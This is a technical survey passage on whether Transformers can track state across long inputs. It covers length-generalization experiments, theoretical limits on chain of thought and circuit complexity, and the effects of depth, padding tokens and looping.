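Meyer and colleagues also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, and saw the same abrupt drop on longer ones. The counting argument is less convincing here because the prompt contains the string to be copied, so it grows with the output. Their separate limit for prompts of any length is exponential in the width of the vectors, and for a width of 768 it would be more than $10^{200}$ tokens. The failure to copy looks more like the other failures of length generalization. Huang and colleagues had proved that copying arbitrary strings lies outside C-RASP, and in their experiments Transformers generalized when no token repeated in the string but struggled when tokens did.

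## What happens when Transformers are trained on state tracking directly?

Two studies found that Transformers trained on short problems often fail on longer ones of the same kind. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. In some cases, the networks fit their training data perfectly, but no amount of extra data helped on longer inputs. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters on parity, using strings of 10 to 21 bits. The largest model failed on longer strings in much the same way as the smallest.

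In another experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits, so that no position was unfamiliar, and varied only the number of 1s. A model fine-tuned on strings with 10 to 20 1s got all such strings right, but did no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more. It had apparently learned the answer for each count it had seen, not that each 1 flips the state.

### How many examples does a Transformer need?

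Ebrahimi and colleagues ran over 200,000 trainings to find the fewest examples that small networks need when the training data covers every sequence length they will be given. The two tasks were adding a sequence of numbers modulo $m$ and composing rearrangements of five objects. Most of the published figures are for addition, which is the parity task when $m = 2$.

They compared three kinds of supervision. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and $m = 5$, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0:

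| Supervision | What the network learns to produce |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0, after the whole sequence |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, written out after the whole sequence |
| Label at each token | 2 on reading the first number, 3 on reading the second, and so on |

Chain of thought and a label at each token give the network the same totals to learn from. But with chain of thought, the network can read the total it has just written, so each step is a single addition. With a label at each token, its earlier answers are not fed back in, so it has to compute the total at every position in one forward pass.

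A training set counted as large enough if at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates, five random seeds each) made almost no errors on unseen sequences of the same lengths. The largest sets had about 16 million sequences, or nearly all possible sequences if there were fewer than that. Here are the smallest sufficient sets when the lengths ranged from 2 to 20:

| Task | Network | Final answer only | Chain of thought | Label at each token |
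|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer, 6 layers | not learned | 744 | 2,000 |
| Parity | LSTM, 1 layer | 64 | 13,400 | 2 |
| Addition modulo 5 | Transformer, 6 layers | not learned | 1,700 | 2 million |
| Addition modulo 5 | LSTM, 1 layer | not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

For addition modulo 5, the Transformer needed over a thousand times as many examples with a label at each token as with chain of thought. The LSTM needed fewer examples with a label at each token than with chain of thought. Labels at each token match the way it updates its memory, whereas chain of thought requires it to store the entire input in a fixed-size memory before it starts writing. A second recurrent network, which multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends on the current number, learned addition modulo 5 from 10 labelled sequences.

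The failures with only a final answer are the most striking. The Transformer trained on nearly all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings and still could not give the parity of the few it had not seen.

These counts are optimistic because they reflect the best of 15 runs. The chain-of-thought figures are even more optimistic because, during testing, the researchers gave the network the correct earlier totals instead of the ones it had written, so its mistakes could not build up. With a label at each token, a six-layer network needed 11,700 examples to learn parity at lengths up to 30, while a two-layer network needed 364,000.

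### Does practice at one length help at another?

A network that has learned a single reusable update should benefit from examples of any length. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the cost of learning each length separately with the cost of learning all of them together:

$$\kappa = \frac{N_2 + N_3 + \dots + N_L}{N_{\text{joint}}} .$$

Here $N_n$ is the size of the smallest training set from which a network learns length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the size of the smallest from which one network learns every length from 2 to $L$. If the network reuses what it learns across lengths, $\kappa$ is well above 1. If it learns a separate solution for each length, $\kappa$ is about 1, and if those solutions interfere with each other, $\kappa$ falls below 1.

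For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the Transformer's $\kappa$ was about 1 or less under all three kinds of supervision. With chain of thought it was 0.28, meaning one network trained on all nine lengths needed about three and a half times as many examples as nine separate networks combined. Recurrent networks scored far above 1 when they were trained with only final answers or with a label at each token. The same pattern appeared with rearrangements of five objects, and in Transformers built to the designs of Llama 3 and Pythia.

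In another set of runs, the training set included every sequence of one length before adding any longer ones. With chain of thought, the Transformer needed 2.4 million examples to learn addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 10. There are 2.44 million sequences of two to nine numbers from 0 to 4, so it seems to have learned ten-number sequences only once its training set included some. The recurrent network with the input-dependent matrix, trained with a label at each token, needed about 25 examples to reach length 20. There are 25 pairs of numbers from 0 to 4, so training on pairs was nearly enough.

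One result fits this account less well. With a label at each token, learning addition modulo 5 took 9,200 examples when every sequence had 20 numbers, but 2 million when lengths varied from 2 to 20. Only one in 19 of the mixed sequences had the full length, which would explain a 19-fold increase, but the increase was more than 200-fold. Learning a separate solution for each length doesn't obviously explain the rest, because a labelled sequence of 20 numbers contains a labelled example of every shorter length.

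On sequences twice as long as those in training, the Transformer was close to chance for every modulus, length and kind of supervision. The recurrent networks trained with a label at each token were nearly always perfect.

### Larger networks and up to 64,000 updates

These networks were small and trained on at most 30 numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which defined the four levels of difficulty, also describes a much larger experiment. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal built a benchmark called StateBench and trained networks with 275 million parameters on it from scratch.

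Each StateBench problem gives starting values for 2 to 16 variables, then a list of assignments, and asks for the final values. The four levels are versions of the same problem, with the same variables and with the assignments in the same places, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update. Suppose `a` is 8, `c` is 10, and the hardest version swaps them. Leaving out the temporary variable that the swap uses, the versions are:

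| Level | Updates to `a` and `c` | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General | `a` and `c` swap values | 10, 8 |
| Soluble | `a` goes up by 2, `c` goes down by 2 | 10, 8 |
| Aperiodic | `a` is set to 10, `c` is set to 8 | 10, 8 |
| R-trivial | `a` is set to 8 again, `c` is set to 10 again | 8, 10 |

The researchers trained the networks on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. At the r-trivial and aperiodic levels, Transformers did well at the training lengths. Those without position codes got worse as soon as problems had more than 256 assignments, while those with rotary codes continued to do well up to about ten times the training length. At the soluble level, Transformers also did not fully generalize to longer problems. At the general level, they did not completely learn the task even at the training lengths. Recurrent and hybrid networks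 generalized almost perfectly to longer problems at the first three levels, and learned swaps at the training lengths.

The r-trivial result departs from theory, since Transformers and C-RASP can both express every r-trivial task. In this version, every assignment after the first repeats a variable's original value, so a long problem contains many copies of the answer. The network only has to find one and match it to the right variable. Training still produced a solution that works only at familiar lengths, which suggests a problem of learning rather than expressivity.

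Transformers failed on StateBench's swaps, even though Li and colleagues had trained Transformers to compose 100 rearrangements. Their training data gave the correct result after every rearrangement, whereas a StateBench example gives only the final values. The Transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained with only a final answer did badly, so this difference could well explain much of the gap, though nobody has tested it on StateBench's own problems.

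Transformers can learn swaps from final answers alone if the sequences are short enough. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained networks on 2 to 10 swaps of five objects, with each swap as a single token. They also tested them on longer sequences, and counted an answer as right only if all five objects were correct:

| Transformer | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
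|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 100% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 12 layers, twice as wide | not given | 38.1% | 0% |

Merging 40 swaps in pairs takes only six layers, so both networks had enough depth in principle. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports the same collapse on a longer test. After 256 swaps, an ordinary Transformer got the final arrangement right 0.85% of the time, about the same as picking one of the 120 arrangements at random (0.83%). *PAR* (2026), which uses the same test, describes training on at most 32 moves.

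### Does it help to start with easy examples?

Parity and similar tasks are hard to learn because every input matters, so a natural idea is to begin with examples where few inputs do. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal measured each StateBench problem's sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. Median sensitivity was 0.08 at the two easier levels, 0.76 at the soluble level and 0.75 at the general level. Even among general problems, the networks did worse on the more sensitive ones.

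They then retrained the networks on the general problems in order of increasing sensitivity. This made almost no difference to recurrent networks, hybrids or Transformers without position codes. Transformers with rotary codes improved slightly at the training lengths. Jung and colleagues also trained from easy to hard, raising the maximum from 2 swaps to 10 over the first 8,000 training steps, but their Transformers still failed on longer sequences.

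### When do Transformers extend to longer inputs?

Some experiments report success, but their conditions matter. In the clearest case, Yang and colleagues trained small Transformers on tasks in C-RASP, and the models stayed nearly perfect on sequences ten times as long as those in training. The researchers selected the best runs and gave the correct state after every symbol during training. They also put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state there, so the network could not simply read the answer off the latest symbol.

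Success can depend on small details of the task. Their Transformers generalized to longer strings made of the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, but not to longer strings made of `ab` and `aabb`. In both languages, the number of a's minus the number of b's is the same at two points that the network must tell apart. In the first language, this difference is −1 after both `b` and `bba`. A network can separate them by counting how often the difference has been −1 and how often it has been −2. In the second language, the difference is 1 after both `a` and `aab`. Counting doesn't help there, because each `ab` block also adds to the count of 1s.

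Other successes are narrower. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers to add two integers, which involves tracking a carry from one digit to the next. With the right data format and position codes, the networks handled numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training. But results varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

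In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained Transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five runs each. The Transformers generalized to longer inputs reliably enough to count as successful on majority, the task of deciding whether most bits are ones. On the task of recalling what followed the previous occurrence of the current symbol, 5 of the 27 combinations succeeded. On matching brackets nested to any depth, only one run of one combination did.

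No position code was best for every task. In tests by Altabaa and colleagues, codes based on distance worked for finding the previous occurrence of a symbol, but only networks without position codes succeeded on brackets. This may partly explain why rotary codes helped on StateBench, where the network has to find a named variable, while Transformers without position codes did so well on Yang and colleagues' tasks. But the experiments also differ in network size, input text and how many runs the researchers chose from, so position codes may not be the main reason for the different results.

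### How much can small experiments tell us?

A failure in one of these experiments is hard to interpret, because a different training recipe might have worked. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on the parity of just 8 bits. Their largest training set had 65,536 examples drawn from only 256 possible strings, yet accuracy on those examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in five runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a six-layer Transformer that, in its best run, learned the parity of 10-bit strings from 364 examples and did well on strings it had not seen.

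A Transformer is expressive enough to store 256 answers, so Altabaa and colleagues conclude, like Hahn and Rofin, that the main obstacle here is learning.

With artificial tasks, unlike ordinary text, researchers can set the number of states and updates exactly, and they know that the network has to track the state and can't guess it from context. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out much of what makes code, long interactions with a user or the control of a robot difficult. The data requirements they measured might be higher or lower in such settings.

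Results from small networks don't always carry over to language models either. Altabaa and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to five large pretrained models with their reasoning mode turned off. The large models failed on the majority task and on fetching an item by its position in a list when the inputs reached 128 items, although small Transformers had learned both. But at least one large model could reliably check whether a given link appears in a list of links, which the small networks had failed to learn when trained only on final answers.

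Some evidence suggests that the harder levels matter for real programs. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions with known inputs and outputs. Many of its programs had very high sensitivity and many very low, with fewer in between. So in some code, most steps affect the result, as they do in the soluble and general problems that Transformers struggled with. Counters and swaps have almost the same sensitivity, so we can't tell from sensitivity which of those two levels the code belongs to.

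## How much does writing out the intermediate states help?

The limits in the previous sections apply to a Transformer that answers in a single forward pass. If the model writes a chain of thought first, each token gets its own pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain.

In the cup game, a model could write the row after every swap: BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE and so on, up to AEBDC. To write BCDAE, it needs only the previous row, BCADE, and the third swap, (3,4). If each row is one token, a six-layer network goes through 600 layers in sequence for 100 swaps and 6,000 for 1,000 swaps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing a result down resets its depth to zero, so the first layer of the next pass can read a row even if only a deep layer could compute it.

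### What a network can compute with written steps

Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can carry out any circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one for each gate. Each position vector specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it takes as inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the result becomes the next token. For example, to check whether only the second of two bits is 1, with the bits given as tokens 1 and 2, the network writes the opposite of the first bit as token 3, then writes the AND of tokens 2 and 3 as token 4.

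A circuit can run a finite automaton with a fixed number of gates per symbol, so a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the input is enough for any automaton, including the one for five cups. However, the position vectors encode a particular circuit, so a new input length may require new vectors.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed a network that uses the same weights at every length. It runs any finite automaton on $n$ symbols with $n+1$ written steps. The current state is always the last token in the text, so the network only has to find the next input symbol. It counts the states it has written so far and looks up the symbol at that position. To do the lookup, it represents each number $k$ as a vector of length 1:

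$$\phi(k) = \frac{(k,\,1,\,-k,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2k^2+2}} .$$

The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so a head that copies from the highest-scoring position finds the right symbol.

The same technique lets a Transformer run a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, at one token per machine step. Each token records only what changed, and the network finds a memory cell's contents by looking up the latest change to it. With polynomially many written tokens, Transformers can therefore solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They can't solve any others with that many tokens, because a computer can carry out each forward pass in polynomial time.

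These proofs assume logarithmic precision, averaging hard attention and a slightly non-standard form of layer normalization. Merrill and Sabharwal also say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

A very short chain of thought adds little. Suppose a network writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, before it answers. A circuit can test all 1,024 possible texts at once, checking whether the network would have written each token given the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. This works with constant depth and polynomial size as long as the number of written tokens grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

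Li, Liu and colleagues used this argument to prove that fixed-precision Transformers that write only logarithmically many tokens stay within AC0. If they use fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision instead, the limit is TC0. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, these Transformers need to write more than logarithmically many tokens to play the cup game at every length.

They also trained networks to compose rearrangements of five objects, one sequence length at a time. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, even when the training data labelled each input token with the partial result. Networks that wrote out the partial results and read them back were much more accurate, even with few layers.

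### How long does the text have to be?

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a long chain of thought. Their results concern unique hard attention, in which each head copies from a single position. In the table, each length is up to a constant factor:

| Task | Written tokens required | Shortest known chain of thought |
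|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-bit numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$, for the whole product |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Whether a path connects two of the $V$ points in a network with $E$ links | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

The proof extends the method that showed parity is outside AC0. One can fix a fraction of the input bits so that every vector in the network depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits. Fixing a constant number of further bits is then enough to determine any one written token. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing bits for every token determines the whole chain, and therefore the answer, while most of the input bits are still free. That is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. The result doesn't rely on TC0 ≠ NC1, and it holds however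 wide the vectors are.

A hard-attention Transformer can recognize a finite automaton's language without writing any intermediate steps if the language is in AC0. Otherwise, the number of steps it must write grows linearly with the input length. Aperiodic word problems, such as tracking overwritten variables, need no written steps, while tracking counters or swaps needs linearly many.

These bounds don't apply directly to ordinary attention, which can compute parity without any written steps if it has enough precision. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether other models of attention allow a much shorter chain of thought that a Transformer can also learn.

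In their own parity experiments, with up to 500 bits, they shortened the text by keeping only every $k$th running parity. The networks succeeded up to about $k = 3$. In the cup game, this would mean writing only every fourth row, BCDEA and then AEBDC, and merging four swaps in each forward pass. If the network merges updates in pairs, a fixed number of layers can shorten the text only by a constant factor.

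In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) studies a task that combines the parity of a string with one bit of the string, chosen by a query. Steifer proves that for fixed-precision Transformers with softmax attention, the intermediate text must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length $n$. The enumeration argument makes this bound plausible, because a circuit that tests every possible text has a size exponential in the length of the text, and a constant-depth circuit for parity needs a size exponential in a power of $n$. Steifer also shows that a hybrid of attention and recurrence can do the task without writing any intermediate text.

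Earlier upper bounds on the length of the chain of thought were much less practical for more complicated algorithms. A Turing machine can reach a distant memory cell only by moving along its tape one cell at a time, so it can need about $t^2$ steps to run a program that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary computer. A chain of thought that imitates the Turing machine then needs about $t^2$ tokens.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write out such programs directly. After each instruction, the network writes the memory addresses that changed and their new values. To read an address, it looks up the latest value written there. If each memory entry has $w$ bits, an instruction takes about $w$ tokens, or about $w^2$ for multiplication or division. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps with 14-bit entries. Ignoring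 constant factors, this needs 140,000 tokens, compared with 100 million for the Turing machine.

No chain of thought with a fixed vocabulary can do much better, because writing a $w$-bit value takes about $w$ tokens. But the construction needs wider vectors as problems get longer. Li, Svete and colleagues avoid this in two other versions, one in which the model writes vectors instead of tokens and one with an added recurrent layer.

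This matters for state tracking when the state is large. A model can restate a row of five cups with five letters, but for a program with 1,000 variables, it would have to write 1,000 values after every line. Writing only the variable that changed takes a few tokens, but then the model has to find every other variable's latest value earlier in the text.

### Finding the next update

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that training can teach a network to use written steps well. Parity illustrates one difficulty. At each step, the network must combine the current parity, which is the last token written, with the next bit of the string. Combining two bits is trivial, so the difficulty is finding the next bit. If the network writes the running parities after an $n$-bit string, that bit is always exactly $n$ tokens back. Training on strings of 10 to 20 bits therefore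 covers only distances of 10 to 20, but a 40-bit string requires looking back 40 tokens.

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, tested whether this is what goes wrong. They fine-tuned small pretrained language models on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. They tried several formats for the written steps, illustrated here with the string 1011:

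| Format | Example | Strings longer than 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | `1011 = 1` | failed |
| Parities after the string | `1011 = 1101` | barely better |
| Each parity right after its bit | `1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1` | perfect |
| Matching random words | `cat 1 sun 0 map 1 jar 1 = cat 1 sun 1 map 0 jar 1` | perfect |
| Random words that don't match | `cat 1 sun 0 map 1 jar 1 = pen 1 oak 1 fig 0 ice 1` | failed |
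| Numbers, with `a` for 0 and `b` for 1 | `1 b 2 a 3 b 4 b = 1 b 2 b 3 a 4 b` | failed |

The matching words let the model search by content, which attention does well, instead of by position. After writing `cat 1`, the model can find `cat` in the input, copy the next word, `sun`, and then read the bit that follows. Putting the same `#` in front of every bit didn't help, and neither did a repeating cycle of ten colour names, because both leave it unclear which bit comes next. Numbers failed at least partly because none above 20 appeared in training.

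On a 40-bit string with the parities written after it, the model's attention followed the correct bits up to the 20th and then scattered. With matching words, it stayed on the right bits almost perfectly.

When the model wrote each parity right after its bit, the researchers inserted the input bits into the text one at a time. A model that receives the whole string at the start would have to find and copy each bit itself, which makes this format harder to use in practice. Matching words don't need to be inserted, since the model did nearly as well when it wrote them itself. But they didn't help a network trained from random weights, so using them may require skills learned from ordinary text.

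In the later experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues, chain of thought didn't help Transformers with longer sequences, probably because of the same difficulty. The running totals in those experiments also came after the whole input.

A row of cups doesn't show which swap comes next, so the model also has to keep track of its place in the sequence. One solution is to restate the remaining work at every step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested this on tasks that apply a series of operations to a string, such as duplicating, reversing and substituting. In one format, each written step repeated the current string and the operations still to do. Without this information, the model was worse at tasks with several steps. But restating the remaining work makes the output much longer. For 100 swaps, the lists of remaining swaps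 would add up to 4,950 entries, while a label for each swap would add only 100.

### Which chains of thought work at any length?

C-RASP, the counting language used to predict which tasks Transformers generalize on, can also describe networks that write a chain of thought. The program then chooses each token based on the input and everything written so far. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that with a fixed vocabulary, these programs can only decide problems in TC0, however long the text they write. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such program can solve the cup game at every length. For any problem outside TC0, Huang and colleagues' idealized learner will fail on some longer inputs, no matter how long its training examples are.

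This doesn't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which provides, for any automaton, a single network that runs it at every length. Their network finds the next symbol by comparing position numbers exactly. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, the matching scores differ by only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, far too little to register in 32-bit numbers. The idealized learner chooses among networks with limited precision, so it can't use this method.

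Kraus and colleagues trace the failure to two operations that C-RASP can't perform, and they address each separately. The first is copying arbitrary strings, which includes finding the next update in a long list. The second is retrieving the latest of several values written for the same thing.

For the first, they give every input item its own label, called a signpost, and the model repeats the label in its text when it uses the item. This resembles the matching words, but the labels come in a fixed order, so the model can work out the next one. Training examples start at a random place in that order, so the model sees all the labels, including the ones it will need for longer inputs. The numbers in the 2024 experiment always started at 1, so the model never saw any above 20.

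For the second, the model writes each change as a pair of old and new values. Because counting is something C-RASP can do, the model can then find the current value without looking for the latest change. A cell contains $x$ exactly when

$$[\text{cell started with } x] + (\text{changes to } x) - (\text{changes from } x) = 1,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the cup game, place 1 starts with A, and its changes are A→B at swap 1, B→C at swap 5 and C→A at swap 8. For A the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while for B and C it is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so place 1 holds cup A.

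With unlimited signposts, a C-RASP-style program can use this format to run any Turing machine, using about four tokens per step. The idealized learner then generalizes to longer inputs. Real models have a finite vocabulary, but their input length is also limited. Kraus and colleagues estimate that a model that can read $N$ tokens needs only about $N/2$ signposts.

Position codes offer another solution. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that C-RASP programs with a chain of thought can carry out any computation if the input is a single repeated symbol. This is compatible with the TC0 limit because the only information in such an input is its length, and a separate circuit for each length can have the answer built in. The programs can't carry out every computation on arbitrary inputs, but they can if a special kind of relative position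 code is added. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet used those codes to train a language model.

### Do these formats work in practice?

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. For parity, the usual format writes the running parity after every bit, so `0010100` becomes `E E O O E E E`. Networks trained on this format failed on longer strings. The alternative starts with `E` and adds a letter only when a 1 changes the parity, which gives `E O E`. The network alternates between the two letters until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input, so it only has to compare two counts and never has to find a particular bit. Networks trained on this format generalized well to strings twice as long as those in training.

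With signposts alone, the networks could track swaps of five objects over sequences up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. An analysis of a simpler version, with only two kinds of object, showed why both help. Signposts greatly reduced errors in copying the next swap, but the networks still updated the state incorrectly on longer sequences. Adding the record of changes kept these update errors rare.

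The results for swaps are less robust than those for parity. For each format, Kraus and colleagues averaged the three best runs, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs. They trained on seven million examples and gave extra weight to the tokens that matter most, such as signposts. Even so, when they trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run generalized to longer sequences. They suspect these networks needed more training, because writing out a swap takes many more tokens than writing out a bit.

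They also tried the formats on three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five worked examples in each prompt and no further training. Signposts generally made the models more accurate on swaps and on evaluating logical formulas, and the benefit grew with problem length. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They did much better when each reassignment had a comment such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0`. Those comments already contain some of the tracking, because writing them requires knowing the old value.

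It should be easy to number a long list of updates and ask the model to repeat each number as it works through them. Recording changes is harder outside artificial tasks. In a program, the variables and their values are explicit, but Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that for many real problems it isn't obvious what the model should count as a cell or a change.

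## Can a Transformer be given more steps without writing them down?

A chain of thought is slow because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. A developer can also give a Transformer more computation without a chain of thought. Adding layers or running the same layers several times adds sequential steps to a forward pass. Appending blank tokens to the input, or training the network on written steps and then removing them, adds no sequential steps but can make a task easier to learn.

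### How many layers are enough?

Merging $n$ updates in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a network whose depth grows at that rate can run any finite automaton. The 2022 construction by Liu and colleagues needs new weights for each maximum length and leaves out the standard residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction without these restrictions. It runs one block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, followed by nine final layers, and uses the same weights at every length.

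The network keeps a set of active positions, each holding the combined effect of a block of updates. At first every position is active and holds its own update. In each round, each active position merges its block with the one held by the active position before it, and then every second active position drops out, starting with the first. With eight swaps, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 are still active after one round, positions 4 and 8 after two, and position 8 after three. If the number of swaps isn't a power of two, a token at the end collects the leftover blocks. With seven swaps, it collects swap 7, then swaps 5–6, then swaps 1–4.

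Most of the eight layers are used to track which positions are still active. Because the weights are the same in every round, the network has to compute this for each position by counting the active positions so far and checking whether the count is even. A network without repeated layers can have this information built into each layer, which reduces the total to $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers.

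| Updates | Liu and colleagues, new weights per length | Merrill and Sabharwal, new weights per length | Merrill and Sabharwal, one repeated block | Line fitted to trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 33 | 65 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 89 | 32 |
| 1 million | 20 | 85 | 169 | 80 |

By the formula for networks without repeated layers, 32 layers are enough for any automaton on up to 64 updates, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give limits of 107 and 440,000 updates because they ignore the formula's rounding up. These results are for the best possible weights, and they assume logarithmic precision and averaging hard attention.

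Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if the width of its vectors grows as a power of $n$. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the number of layers has to grow for the cup game, but this doesn't prove that it has to grow as fast as $\log n$. A circuit that merges $k$ blocks at a time needs only $\log n / \log k$ rounds, with a lookup table of $120^k$ entries. If $k$ grows like $\log n$, the table's size is still polynomial in $n$, so the number of rounds in a circuit can grow slightly more slowly than $\log n$.

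The evidence that depth has to grow like $\log n$ in practice comes from experiments. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary Transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 even rearrangements of five objects, with the correct result as a label at every token. For each network size, they took the best run and found the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. With vectors of 512 numbers and 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers $d$ needed to reach position $n$ was close to

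$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 .$$

Six layers reached about 23 updates and 24 layers about 310, so doubling the number of updates took about five more layers. The last column of the table is therefore an extrapolation for 1,000 or more updates. Width helped far less. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven updates, and at that rate a six-layer network would need vectors of about $5 \times 10^{14}$ numbers to reach 310.

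The constants probably depend on the training recipe. The line predicts about 55 updates for 12 layers, but the 12-layer Pythia networks described earlier stayed accurate almost up to 100. All these lengths were within the training range, so the experiment doesn't test whether a deeper network is more accurate on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

### What do blank tokens add?

A pause token, or padding token, is a filler symbol such as "..." that a developer appends to the input. Each one gives the network another vector to compute with. Because the network processes them all in the same forward pass, they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

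*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that with polynomially many padding tokens, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had left open whether Transformers could solve all of them. In the proof, each padding token stands for a combination of input positions. To check whether any token occurs twice in an input of $n$ tokens, for example, the network can use $n^2$ padding tokens, one for each pair of positions. One layer compares the two tokens in each pair, and the next checks whether any pair matched. Every TC0 problem has a formula built from such checks and the quantifiers "for all" and "for most pairs". A formula with $k$ variables takes $n^k$ padding tokens, or a million for two variables and 1,000 input tokens.

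At logarithmic precision, idealized Transformers can already solve every soluble state-tracking task without padding, and padding can't take them further unless TC0 equals NC1. Padding makes more difference at fixed precision. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that with polynomially many pause tokens, fixed-precision Transformers whose vector width grows like $\log n$ can solve exactly the problems in AC0, but only some of them without pause tokens. AC0 includes every state-tracking task that needs only overwritable registers, but not parity.

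London and Kanade also trained two-layer Transformers on the parity of 20 to 300 bits. With only the final answer as a label, no version did better than chance at any length, so they added extra labels, called hints. The version with pause tokens had one per bit, and the label on the $j$th pause token was whether the input had at least $j$ ones. For 1011 these labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, and their alternating sum, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0, is 1 because the number of ones is odd. This is nearly the same method as the counting circuit for parity, with pause tokens as the gates.

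Without pause tokens, the causally masked network's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing the mask, so that every position could use the whole input, kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the masked network with pause tokens did better still. But the masked network without pause tokens was trained with different hints. Its early positions can't count 1s that come later in the input, so its labels were the running parities, which are much harder to compute in parallel. The comparison therefore shows that pause tokens make an easier kind of supervision possible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions. London and Kanade describe the practical value of pause tokens as limited, because models need many of them and special training to use them.

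### Running the same layers again

A looped Transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, and can use more loops for longer inputs. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out what such networks can solve when they also have polynomially many padding tokens. Here AC$^d$ and TC$^d$ are like AC0 and TC0, except that the circuits' depth may grow like $(\log n)^d$:

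| Number of loops | Fixed precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | TC0 |
| Grows like $\log n$ | AC1 | TC1 |
| Grows like $(\log n)^d$ | AC$^d$ | TC$^d$ |

The table holds for both softmax and averaging hard attention, although the proofs for softmax let the weights depend on the input length. Making the vectors wider than about $\log n$ bits does not change these results. The cup game is in NC1, which both AC1 and TC1 contain, so about $\log n$ loops are enough to solve it at every length, even at fixed precision.

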